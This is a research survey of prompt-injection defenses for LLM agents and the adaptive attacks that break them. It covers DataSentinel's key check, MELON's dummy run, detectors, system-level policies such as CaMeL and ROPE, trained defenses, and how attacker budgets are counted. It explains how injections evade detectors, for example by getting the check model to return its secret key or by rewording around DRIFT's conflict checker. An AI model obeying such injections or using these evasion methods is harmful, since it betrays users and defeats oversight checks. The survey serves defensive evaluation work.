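Data Sentinel and MELON do not try to recognize an injection from its wording. Each checks whether the incoming text disturbs a hidden test.

DataSentinel uses a form of known-answer detection in which a second model must repeat a random secret key. Its developers fine-tuned that model to be especially easy to hijack, so that it would fail to return the key whenever an injection was present. According to *DataSentinel*, the detector missed at most 6% of the developers' own adaptive attacks in all but one case. It missed 87% when both the user's task and the injected task were to judge the sentiment of a text.

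Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, showed that the flaw goes much deeper than that one exception. The attacker can't guess the key, but doesn't need to, because the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. An injection can therefore get the second model to return the key on the attacker's behalf. They write the share of injections that the test misses as:

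missed = ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the probability that the second model follows the check's own instruction, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injection. Following an ordinary injection does not make the model return the key, so only ε₁ affects the result of the check. Both probabilities affect it when the injection is adaptive, because the model then returns the key by following either instruction.

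Suppose that before fine-tuning, the second model follows the check in 30% of cases, the injection in 30%, and neither in the rest. The detector then misses 30% of ordinary injections and 60% of adaptive ones. After fine-tuning, the model follows the check in 2% of cases and the injection in 95%. The detector now misses only 2% of ordinary injections, which its developers see as a great improvement, but it misses 97% of adaptive ones.

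Choudhary and colleagues wrote one injection template by hand, with no optimization, and tested it against Data Sentinel with seven injected tasks. The detector caught between 1% and 13% of the injections for six of the tasks, and 53.5% for summarization, the task its developers had used in training. Compared with the same model before fine-tuning, it did about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one. The attack assumes that the attacker controls the entire text, which makes it stronger but also easier for a person to notice.

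Nasr and colleagues beat Data Sentinel in another way, by making the injection read as a clarification of the user's task. The user's task was to judge sentiment and the attacker's was to identify spam, or the reverse, and their attacker model learned to redefine one task in terms of the other. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defense.

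An attacker who knows about MELON's second run can write an injection that behaves differently during that run. This raised the search's attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 76% to 95%. The 76% is arguably the more serious result, since it shows that the check often failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about it. MELON also lowered utility on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 58%.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, explains MELON's failure better than Data Sentinel's. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the dummy request, which is part of the published design. Data Sentinel relies on a fresh random key, as the principle allows, but puts that key where a hijacked model could reveal it.

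### The model under the defense

The same defense can give very different results on different models. Nasr and colleagues ran their search on four:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
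| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% | 84% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |

With spotlighting, more than half of the adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini failed, but a quarter failed with no defense at all, so spotlighting accounts for at most 28 percentage points. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made a difference of one point. A paper that tested spotlighting only on GPT-5 Mini could therefore overstate how well it works.

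Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness to the undefended model. That fits the results for three of the models but not GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting reduced the number of successful attacks from about 60 to about 38 out of 80 cases. Chance may explain part of the gap, since they ran the search once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. A model trained to give weight to developer instructions may also benefit more from a defensive prompt. Someone could check this by repeating the search several times with and without spotlighting.

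Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned as a defense, so comparing the last two columns shows the effect of adding that training to another defense. The ASR fell by 11 points with MELON and changed by four points or less with the other defenses. The static template succeeded in at most 6% of cases in every row of the Meta-SecAlign column, and never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini.

Choosing a different model can help more than adding a detector. Under AutoDojo, GPT-5.4-mini with no defense had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard (8.7% against 28.0%) and much higher utility (77.2% against 43.9%). AutoDojo's search is fairly short, so the newer model may do worse against a longer one.

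### Smaller effects in other tests, and the developers' side

At least one re-test found less complete failures than the twelve-defense study did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which also proposes its own defense, tested seven of the same defenses and recorded the highest ASR that any attack reached against each. The average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign did best against static attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeeded against them in up to 50.0% of cases.

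AutoDojo also succeeded less often than the search by Nasr and colleagues, probably in large part because its budget was much smaller. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher figures partly to advice that human experts gave the attacker model, but Nasr and colleagues say their search ran without human guidance and report the contest separately. Both studies show that a perfect score against static attacks can be misleading. PIGuard stopped every static injection in both, yet adaptive attacks succeeded in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro in one study and 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini in the other.

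In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at 37 real applications instead of a benchmark. They found that the applications were more vulnerable than the systems researchers usually test, and that both prompting and training defenses had limits. Simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones, so an attacker may not always need the methods described here.

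The defenses' developers do not appear to have published any direct rebuttal of these results. Some had already conceded part of the problem, as StruQ's developers did with GCG and Data Sentinel's did with sentiment analysis. Researchers have mainly responded by building new defenses and testing them with the attacks that broke the old ones.

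## Defenses that report holding up under adaptive attack

A few newer defenses have kept attack success rates low in adaptive tests. Some are system-level and restrict the agent's actions, so they do not have to recognize an injection. Others train the model, as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign did, but use new methods, such as having a second model generate the attacks.

### Restricting what the agent can do

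Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo, their search that rewrites injections, against four system-level defenses:

- Progent has a language model turn the user's request into rules about which tool calls the agent may make. The model can revise the rules while the agent works, but an ordinary program enforces them.
- DRIFT has a language model plan the agent's steps from the user's request. At each step, the model checks whether the agent's next action follows the plan.
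- CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where every argument came from against security policies written for that setting.
- ROPE tracks the origin of each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. It blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of from the user.

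A defense can derive its rules from the user's request. If a user asks her assistant when the choir rehearses, answering only requires searching her inbox, so the defense blocks any call to the tool that sends email. An attacker can't get past this check by trying different wordings of an injected note, because the check doesn't use the note's text.

Now suppose she asks the assistant to pay the choir's invoice, which is in her inbox. The rules must permit a payment, and the account number has to come from an email. A stranger who can edit that invoice can substitute their own account number, and a rule that merely permits one payment won't stop the money from going to them. A defense that tracks where data comes from would detect that the number came from an email and block the payment. It would also block payment of a genuine invoice, unless its policy treated the secretary's emails as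 trusted or let the woman confirm the account herself.

AutoDojo's results in the banking setting fit this example. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AutoDojo succeeded in 10.4% of banking cases against both Progent and DRIFT, and in none against CaMeL or ROPE. Over all 389 AgentDojo cases, the results on two models were:

| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: utility | GPT-4o-mini: static ASR | GPT-4o-mini: AutoDojo ASR | GPT-5.4-mini: utility | GPT-5.4-mini: static ASR | GPT-5.4-mini: AutoDojo ASR |
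|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

These results are much better than the detectors' results on GPT-4o-mini, where AutoDojo's ASR was between 15.4% and 49.4%. CaMeL stopped every attack on that model, but its agent completed only 15 of 57 user tasks, compared with 38 without a defense. Progent and ROPE reduced utility far less on GPT-4o-mini, though Progent lowered it by 10.6 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and ROPE lowered it by 10.5 points on GPT-5.4-mini.

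Progent reduced utility much more on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 4 of 60 user tasks with Progent, compared with 28 without it, and AutoDojo still succeeded in 12.7% of cases. ROPE did best on AgentDyn, with 26 tasks completed and an ASR of 2.9%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have required writing extensive policies for each new setting. They cite the AgentDyn paper, which found that CaMeL reduced both utility and ASR to zero on every model tested.

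Four of the six members of the AutoDojo team also developed ROPE, and two of those four had worked on DRIFT. The figures for ROPE therefore come from its own developers, while those for CaMeL and Progent come from people who did not develop those defenses.

### Why DRIFT gives way

AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as static attacks did on all five models. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%, or from about 15 cases to 35. A defense that holds the agent to a plan should not be so sensitive to the wording of an attack.

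Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to a language model inside DRIFT that checks, while the agent is working, whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. This model is something like a detector, and an attacker can reword an injection until the model flags no conflict. In the invoice example, a notice that the payee's account has changed does not appear to conflict with a request to pay the invoice.

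Progent also consults a language model during the run, but only to update rules that a program then enforces. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against Progent on some models, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash (from 1.5% to 3.6%), and slightly lowered it on others. The comparison supports the explanation, but the differences are only a few cases, and Ma and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

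A stronger attack would probably break DRIFT more often. To save money, Ma and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during the search and GPT-4o in the final test, so the attack was never optimized against the final judge. They made the same substitution for Progent and call both defenses' figures lower bounds. On GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT was also the only defense against which one of the four earlier attacks beat AutoDojo with an equal budget.

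### What to attack in a system-level defense

Nasr and colleagues' attacks on twelve defenses are not evidence against system-level defenses, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, none of the twelve was system-level. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also leaves out CaMeL and similar defenses, on the grounds that current benchmarks cannot fairly compare them with defenses that keep the agent's usual loop. In some tasks, an agent that plans before reading any outside text cannot be hijacked, so the task does not test the defense. In others, the agent has to read outside text to learn what to do next, so a defense that sets the plan in advance makes the user's task impossible. A fair comparison needs tasks where both the attack and the user's task depend on untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues would have faced the same problem, since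 they tested most of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo.

AutoDojo is only partly adaptive. It varies the wording of an injection, which matters least to a defense that does not depend on the text, and its attacker model is not told which defense is running. It also keeps AgentDojo's injection tasks, a total of 21 across the three settings used. CaMeL's 0.0% attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini therefore covers only 21 goals, which the benchmark's developers chose without CaMeL in mind. A real attacker who knew CaMeL's policy would choose a goal achievable through the actions it permits.

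Mistakes in ROPE's policies are an obvious target for an adaptive attack. According to Ma and colleagues, an injected value rarely gets past ROPE unless the policy is too permissive. The static template succeeded against ROPE in 15.2% of the Slack cases on GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that its policies there had gaps. A tester could search the policies for arguments that nobody marked as sensitive, then write injection tasks that use them.

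Adaptive attacks can also target the tools that a policy permits. If the woman asks her assistant to answer the secretary's email, the policy must let it send a reply. A stranger who cannot add a recipient but can read the secretary's mail might still get something private into that reply. Tests should also concentrate on requests in which the user lets outside content supply an argument, like the account number on the invoice, because the policy must then either allow a value that someone else wrote or block the task.

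Rules about tool calls also don't protect the agent's answer. The stranger could falsely write that rehearsal has moved to Friday, and the agent might repeat this without making any forbidden call.

A small independent test in 2026 also repeated and extended the Progent developers' adaptive analysis on AgentDojo. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model the developers had not tried. Averaged over three runs, Progent lowered the ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed against Progent did no better, at 2.6%. These results are encouraging, but the attack used a single template, and the test did not include an optimized attack such as GCG. Some injections may also have failed because the model was too weak to carry them out.

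### Training on a wider range of attacks

A model trained to resist prompt injection may learn to resist only the attacks in its training data. RETA, the defense proposed in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, grew out of an experiment in which this happened. Its developers added injections from an RL-Hammer attacker to the training data for Qwen3-4B. The attacker's injections had converged on two patterns, and the attack success rate of a kind of injection outside the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

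RETA therefore pays its attacker model for variety as well as success. The attacker trains by reinforcement learning against a frozen, undefended copy of the model. For each injection, a language model describes the underlying strategy, for example pretending that the user's task is already finished. The program compares this description with a dictionary of strategies that have worked before, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how fully the dictionary explains the new injection. With E as the rating, the reward for variety is:

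r = 1 − (E − 1)/4

An injection that only repeats known strategies is rated 5 and receives no reward, while one rated 2 receives 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary to include successful strategies that it had explained poorly, so repeating them is no longer rewarded.

The defended model then trains on all the successful injections. It earns rewards for refusing the injection task, completing the user task, and reasoning before each tool call in a way that passes a judge's check. The reasoning must identify any text that tries to redirect the agent and justify the call from the user's request alone. The attacker never adapts to the defended model, because the attacker finishes training beforehand, against the undefended model.

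*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), built on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, trains the attacker and defender together, so the attacker keeps adapting. The attacker can also place several injections in one run, revising each after seeing how the agent reacted to the last. The defender earns 1 for completing the user task safely, loses 0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and loses 1 if the attack succeeds. In half of the runs with injections, one side faces an earlier version of its opponent, so that the defender can still handle old attacks.

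In a final stage, the attackers saved during this training attacked two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the program kept runs in which those models completed the user's task safely. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the defender on 5,760 such runs, including some with no injection.

Activation consistency training involves no attacker at all during training, although *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* uses one in the tests. The training data consists of pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection from a fixed set of formats. Just before the model starts to answer, both prompts end in the same few formatting tokens, typically about six. Training pushes the model's internal state at those tokens toward what it would have been without the injection:

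L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(injected prompt)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean prompt)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h[ℓ, t] is the internal state at layer ℓ and token t of the model being trained, and h₀ is the same for the frozen original model. If the difference were zero, the model would begin its answer as though the injection were not there. The method needs no example answers, which saves work with reasoning models, whose answers can include thousands of tokens of reasoning.

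### Testing with the attacker used in training

CoER has the strongest main result. On 1,187 cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it lowered the attack success rate from 41.3% to 0.2%, averaged over three runs. The share of cases in which the agent safely completed the user's task rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

The attacker in that test, however, came from CoER's own training. Zhang and colleagues froze it and ran it on tasks that were not in the training data. The tasks were therefore new to the defender, but it had learned from that attacker and its relatives. Tests with unfamiliar attacks give a different picture:

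| Test | Undefended | After joint training | Finished CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from CoER's training, 1,187 cases | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as the attacker, 949 cases | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| InjecAgent's fixed strings, stronger version | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

The final stage nearly eliminated successes by the attacker used in training. Against GPT-5.4, which played no part in training, it prevented only 16 more successes in 949 cases. GPT-5.4 could rewrite a failed attack only once, so its 14.1% success rate is probably well below what a longer search would reach. The final stage also helped against InjecAgent's attack strings, which were absent from training too, so the defender learned more than how to resist one attacker. However, those strings are static, so they don't test resistance to adaptive attacks.

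Even the familiar attackers succeeded more often with more tries. When Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 59 of the 1,187 cases (5.0%). They also froze the finished defender and trained an attacker against it for longer, but the attacker's ASR never exceeded 0.6%. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has almost no reward to learn from, as happened with plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign.

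The same attacker also did badly against some models without CoER's training. Its ASR against GPT-5.4, this time used as the agent, was 0.8%. The attacker was trained against versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so a low ASR may show only that a model differs from those versions.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by training or running a new attacker on the finished defense. The attacker should preferably start from a different model, because one that shares the defender's base model may overlook the same attacks the defender does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that theirs missed.

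### Weak attacks and new attackers

RETA's developers did run separate attacks on the finished defense. They used six: TAP, a strategy-based search, the genetic search from Nasr and colleagues, AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RETA had trained on AgentDyn tasks and the test used AgentDojo, so the tasks were new as well. The average ASR over the six attacks was:

| Defense | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
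|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 5.00% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 3.75% |

Each attack ran on only 40 cases per model, so RETA's averages correspond to 7 and 9 successful attacks in 240 tries. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign allowed 12, a difference too small to show that RETA is better.

An average over attacks also understates the risk, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works best. On Qwen3-4B that was the genetic search, which succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases with RETA and 23 without a defense. The improvement is clearly real, but with so few cases the attack's true success rate against RETA could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. The developers had also used the genetic search to compare versions of RETA, so the attack was not entirely new to them.

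A bigger concern is that the attacks may have been too weak. The developers picked the 40 cases because the undefended model was vulnerable on them, yet the attacks on undefended Llama succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Meta-SecAlign's ASR in this test is also suspiciously low, since three similar attacks in *SecPO* each broke it in more than 84% of cases. The benchmarks and models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the attacks on RETA ran with smaller budgets or worse settings. RETA might do far worse against *SecPO*'s versions of these attacks.

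In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. RETA's developers attribute this to training rewards that judge the whole run without checking that each action follows from the reasoning before it. In other failures, the model refused to use outside information that the user's task required. Under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, RETA completed 55.8% of user tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign.

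Activation consistency training was tested against the most clearly independent kind of attacker, a new one trained on each defended model. Attackers trained the same way succeeded nearly every time against the five undefended reasoning models, so they were strong enough for a meaningful test. The defense lowered the attack success rate to 37.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It did not withstand the adaptive attacks on Gemma-4-E4B-it, and on Phi-4-reasoning it was not fully effective even against static attacks.

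The adaptive test also reversed the ranking of two defenses on GPT-OSS-20B. In a static test, activation consistency training had an ASR of 29.6%, while a rival method, which trains the model to reproduce the answer it would have given to the clean prompt, had an ASR of 4.4%. Under the trained attackers, the rival's ASR was 57.4%, about 20 points higher than that of activation consistency training.

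All of these tests used single prompts without tools, so they don't show how well activation consistency training would protect an agent. The developers of all three trained defenses ran the tests themselves, and Zhang and colleagues' results come from a single training run. An outside team could learn a good deal by testing RETA and CoER as Meta-SecAlign was tested, with a newly trained attacker and several hundred attempts per case.

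## How much computation and how many attempts to give the attacker

RETA's developers ran six adaptive attacks on their defense, and most attempts failed. Either RETA is strong or the attacks ended too early, and a reader can't tell which without knowing how much effort went into them. Papers call that effort the attacker's budget, but they use "budget" for several different quantities.

### What papers count as budget

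Suppose the stranger who wants the choir assistant to email a remark about flat tenors has set up a copy of the assistant to practice on. The stranger can spend effort in six ways:

- **Target queries.** Each time the copy processes a draft note, the stranger uses one query. For an agent, a query is a complete run, which may include many calls to the model.
- **Attacker-model calls.** A language model writes, revises and judges the notes. This costs money, but the owner of the target never sees it.
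- **GPU time.** The stranger needs this to run the target at home, compute gradients or train an attacker model.
- **Training.** An attacker model uses most of its queries before it attacks any particular case, so the cost per case depends on how many cases share the training.
- **Restarts.** The stranger can run several short searches from different starting points instead of one long search.
- **Attempts at deployment.** These are the notes that reach the woman's real inbox.

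Pandya and colleagues instead use "budget" to mean the number of tokens the attacker may add to the injected instruction. They argue that this number has no natural limit, because models now accept tens of thousands of tokens and a longer string in an email or web page may go unnoticed.

An attack's success rate in preparation can overstate its success rate in deployment. In their evolutionary search, Nasr and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of up to 800 runs succeeded, which measures success on the attacker's practice copy. If the winning injection works only one time in 20, an attacker who sends it once will probably fail. Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each finished injection in six fresh runs.

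A long search can succeed just because it makes more attempts, so a tester who wants to know whether adaptation helped should give unrevised injections the same number of attempts.

### From one attempt to many

ASR@k counts a case as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, its average value is:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

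If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once about 10% of the time with ten attempts, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. A defense with a 1% attack success rate (ASR) therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can send hundreds of emails.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some cases are easier to attack than others. Suppose two agents each have an ASR of 1% per attempt. On the first agent, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding in every case. On the second, every attempt succeeds in one case out of 100 and fails in the rest. After 100 attempts per case, the attacker has succeeded in about 63% of cases on the first agent and 1% on the second.

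Other kinds of dependence between attempts can raise or lower the result. A classifier that blocks a note once will normally block it again, so resending it gains nothing. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, but if those failures alert the target's owner, the attacker may lose access.

The formula is far off for the GPT-5 results from Hofer and colleagues, whose universal TAP injections had an ASR of 4.7% per attempt but broke 30% of the 80 task pairs over four searches. Four single attempts at 4.7% could break at most 19% of pairs, even if every success fell on a different pair. The 30% must therefore include successes from the six repeat runs of each injection, which makes 24 runs per pair. If those runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, they would have broken about 68% of pairs.

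The successes were thus concentrated on certain pairs. Pairs that broke at least once did so in about four of their 24 runs on average. The single-case injections had almost the same ASR but broke only about 14% of pairs, each in roughly eight runs. These figures can't be calculated from the ASR per attempt, so a tester who wants ASR@k has to measure it.

### Published budgets

Published attacks on language models have used very different budgets:

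| Attack | Use of the target | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 500 steps of 512 candidates, for one 20-token suffix | Needs gradients |
| GCG, Hofer and colleagues | 800 steps of 256 candidates | 1.5 hours on one GPU; 21.9 hours for universal filler |
| TAP, Hofer and colleagues | Roughly 100 injections | 0.6 hours; 2.4 hours for a universal injection; calls to GPT-5 are extra |
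| Evolutionary search, Nasr and colleagues | Up to 800 runs per case | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight injections per round |
| Reinforcement learning, Nasr and colleagues | 32 sessions of five attempts per case | Also trains the attacker model |
| Search by Geng and colleagues | Average of 114 queries per case against Meta-SecAlign-8B | A 4-billion-parameter model writes the injections |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 queries per case | Trains a small attacker model for each case |
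| AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues | Six rounds, each testing one new injection on every user task that reads it | Gemini-3.1-Pro writes the injections |
| PISmith, Yin and colleagues | 15,000 queries in training, then one per attempt | Trains a 4-billion-parameter model |
| RL-Hammer | About 99,000 injections in training, then one query per attempt | Trains an 8-billion-parameter model |

The numbers in the middle column count different kinds of work. GCG's original settings come to 256,000 candidates, but for each one the model only computes how likely a fixed piece of text is, which is quick. For each TAP injection, the agent has to respond and a judge has to rate the response. If both single-case attacks in Hofer and colleagues' study ran to their limits, GCG checked about 38 candidates a second, while TAP took about 22 seconds per injection.

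When the evolutionary search broke a case, it seldom needed close to 800 queries. Across the 32 combinations of model and defense (including no defense), the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians understate the defenses' resistance because Nasr and colleagues left out failed cases. For GPT-5 Mini with the PIGuard detector, the median was 82 queries, but the search broke only 49% of cases, so a median over all cases would have been above 800.

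### Why papers disagree about the strongest attack

Yin and colleagues found that PISmith far outperformed searches, with an ASR@1 of 87% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 21% for the best search. But Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo, a search, beat both PISmith and RL-Hammer. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted the budget.

The 87% figure does not count the 15,000 queries used to train the model. Those queries matter little to an attacker who will reuse the model on thousands of cases, but they matter a great deal to an attacker with only one victim.

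Ma and colleagues instead gave every attack the number of target runs that AutoDojo uses in six rounds. If each of their 389 AgentDojo cases took one run per round, the total was about 2,300. For PISmith and RL-Hammer, the limit applied to training, so they had less than a sixth of the queries in PISmith's own experiments and about 2% of the injections in RL-Hammer's. On GPT-4o-mini, the ASR per case was:

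| Defense | Best of four earlier attacks | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

The other two attacks were AgentVigil and TopicAttack. TopicAttack normally doesn't use the target's responses, so Ma and colleagues added a feedback loop like AutoDojo's and used whichever version scored higher.

Search suits a small query budget better than reinforcement learning does, because a new attacker model's first few thousand queries may all fail and provide almost no training signal.

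Ma and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on their published schedules. PISmith's schedule made ten passes over 280 office cases with 16 injections per case, or 44,800 runs, about 19 times AutoDojo's budget. PISmith improved substantially and RL-Hammer also improved, but AutoDojo still had the highest ASR against eight defenses.

This second comparison is fairer on budget, but it favors AutoDojo, which searched on the same tasks that determined its final score. PISmith trained on office tasks and was then tested on agents in the banking, Slack and travel settings. Yin and colleagues had already found that a wider range of training tasks more than doubled PISmith's ASR@1 against GPT-5-nano, so some of its deficit here may come from unfamiliar tasks.

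Attacks with equal target budgets can also differ in their attacker models. AutoDojo used Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much larger model than the ones PISmith and RL-Hammer trained. Its starting injections included some from RL-Hammer, so it also benefited from that attack's training. The results show that AutoDojo performs better with few target runs, but not how much of that advantage comes from its search method.

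A developer testing one defense needs fewer target runs with AutoDojo than with PISmith. AutoDojo would need about 7,500 cases to use as many target runs as PISmith's training did, not counting the runs that score AutoDojo's starting injections, and the largest version of AgentDojo in these studies has 949 cases. A developer with enough compute for both attacks should run both, since PISmith matched AutoDojo against ROPE and one of the earlier attacks beat AutoDojo against DRIFT.

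### Whether to limit the attacker's computation

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They want to know whether a defense works, and treat the effort needed to break it as a separate question. They accept that a system can be protected, as ciphers are, when an attack would need more computation than current technology can deliver. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not have this protection.

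Most tests fall far short of that standard. At the speeds Hofer and colleagues measured, a cluster of 100 GPUs could complete 4,000 single-case TAP searches in a day, or 50 for each of their 80 cases, not counting the calls to GPT-5. They ran four per case. Even the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues ran only once per case, so a larger budget might have raised its 71% result against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

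Ma and colleagues object that testing against an attacker with full knowledge and ample resources shows only whether someone could break a defense in principle. They want a test that is cheap enough for any developer to repeat and that simulates an ordinary attacker, who can post text where an agent will read it, pay for access to a good language model, and count how often the attack works.

Research on jailbreaks provides another argument for limits. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial services cap how often a customer can query a model, and may warn customers or suspend their accounts for repeated malicious queries. An attack that needs 10,000 queries may be impractical against such a service even if it takes little computation.

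Those limits matter only if the attacker has to practice on the real service. Anyone can download Meta-SecAlign or PIGuard and query them on their own hardware without being noticed. A cap on queries is realistic for a product with a private model and filter, which is harder to practice on. The attacker may still get around the cap by spreading queries over several accounts or preparing injections on a similar system.

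Preparation can also justify a lot of effort because an attacker may reuse one injection many times. A day of computation on a cluster isn't worthwhile for an attacker who only wants one person's sent emails, but it might produce a universal injection that the attacker can use on thousands of web pages or sell to other people. A realistic budget therefore depends on the combined value of all the victims to the attacker.

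The right budget also depends on what the test is for. If a paper claims that its defense is robust, the test should allow a large budget, because the claim covers attackers who are willing to use one. A company choosing between two imperfect filters may care about the few dozen extra queries that PIGuard forced on the attacker, which a test with unlimited queries would ignore. But it should give them weight only if something else, such as monitoring, makes each query risky for the attacker.

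The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Nasr and colleagues say it would be interesting to learn how efficiently attacks as strong as theirs could run, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more rounds or better feedback might do better than AutoDojo.

### Measuring success as the budget grows

Instead of choosing one budget, a tester can plot the attack success rate (ASR) at every budget up to a limit, as He et al. propose. They define ASR@B as the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to fulfill within B calls to the target. Because the attack stops at its first success, one set of runs with a limit of 100 calls gives all 100 points on the curve.

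They compared 11 jailbreak attacks in this way, and the ranking changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP succeeded 60.5% of the time after five calls, against 43.5% for Best-of-N, which submits many slightly altered versions of the same request. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. A single prepared template that disguises the request as a coding problem succeeded 62% of the time on its first call, and both Best-of-N and TAP's predecessor, PAIR, needed more than ten calls to match it. A paper that reported results for only one number of calls could have named any of several attacks as the best.

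He and colleagues count target calls because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them. Some researchers instead add up the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) performed by the target, attacker and judge models. Outsiders can only estimate this total for a closed model. The total also treats calls to the target the same as computation on the attacker's own machine, even though the target's owner might notice the calls.

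Counting only calls to the target model can understate how much computation an attack uses, so He and colleagues count calls to the attacker model separately. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and embeds it in a scenario, succeeded in 98.7% of cases on average with only 3.9 target calls. It achieved this partly by having the attacker model rewrite the request many times before the target received it. No attack that used an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate they examined.

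Their average number of target calls counts a failed attack as using the whole budget. With a limit of 100 calls, an attack that succeeds on the tenth call counts as 10, and one that never succeeds counts as 100. This average is more informative than a median that leaves out the failures, but it depends on the limit.

The exact figures may not carry over to prompt injection. He and colleagues tested chatbots, used a 7-billion-parameter attacker model for their main comparison, and relied on a safety classifier to decide which responses were harmful. The classifier's false positives add up over 100 responses per request and may explain some of Best-of-N's rise. For agents, a tester would count complete runs instead of single responses and could check the environment's state instead of using a classifier.

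Some prompt injection papers already include such curves. Nasr and colleagues plotted attack success against the number of queries for the 29 scenarios that both human attackers and the paper's search method attacked. Ma and colleagues measured AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard after two, six and twelve rounds. The ASR had leveled off by the sixth round in the banking and Slack settings but not in travel.

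Pandya and colleagues tested attacks with 20 to 35 added tokens and also found that attacks succeeded more often as tokens were added. SecAlign's developers had tested only 20 tokens, where the success rate was lowest. Pandya and colleagues call for more research on how long an injection a threat model should allow.

If a curve is still rising at the last point, the tester stopped too soon. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may have stopped finding new attacks while weaknesses remained. The evolutionary search usually leveled off well before 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that running more searches in parallel would make better use of extra queries than adding more rounds. Hofer and colleagues likewise suggest that varied restarts may achieve more than optimizing a single injection for longer.

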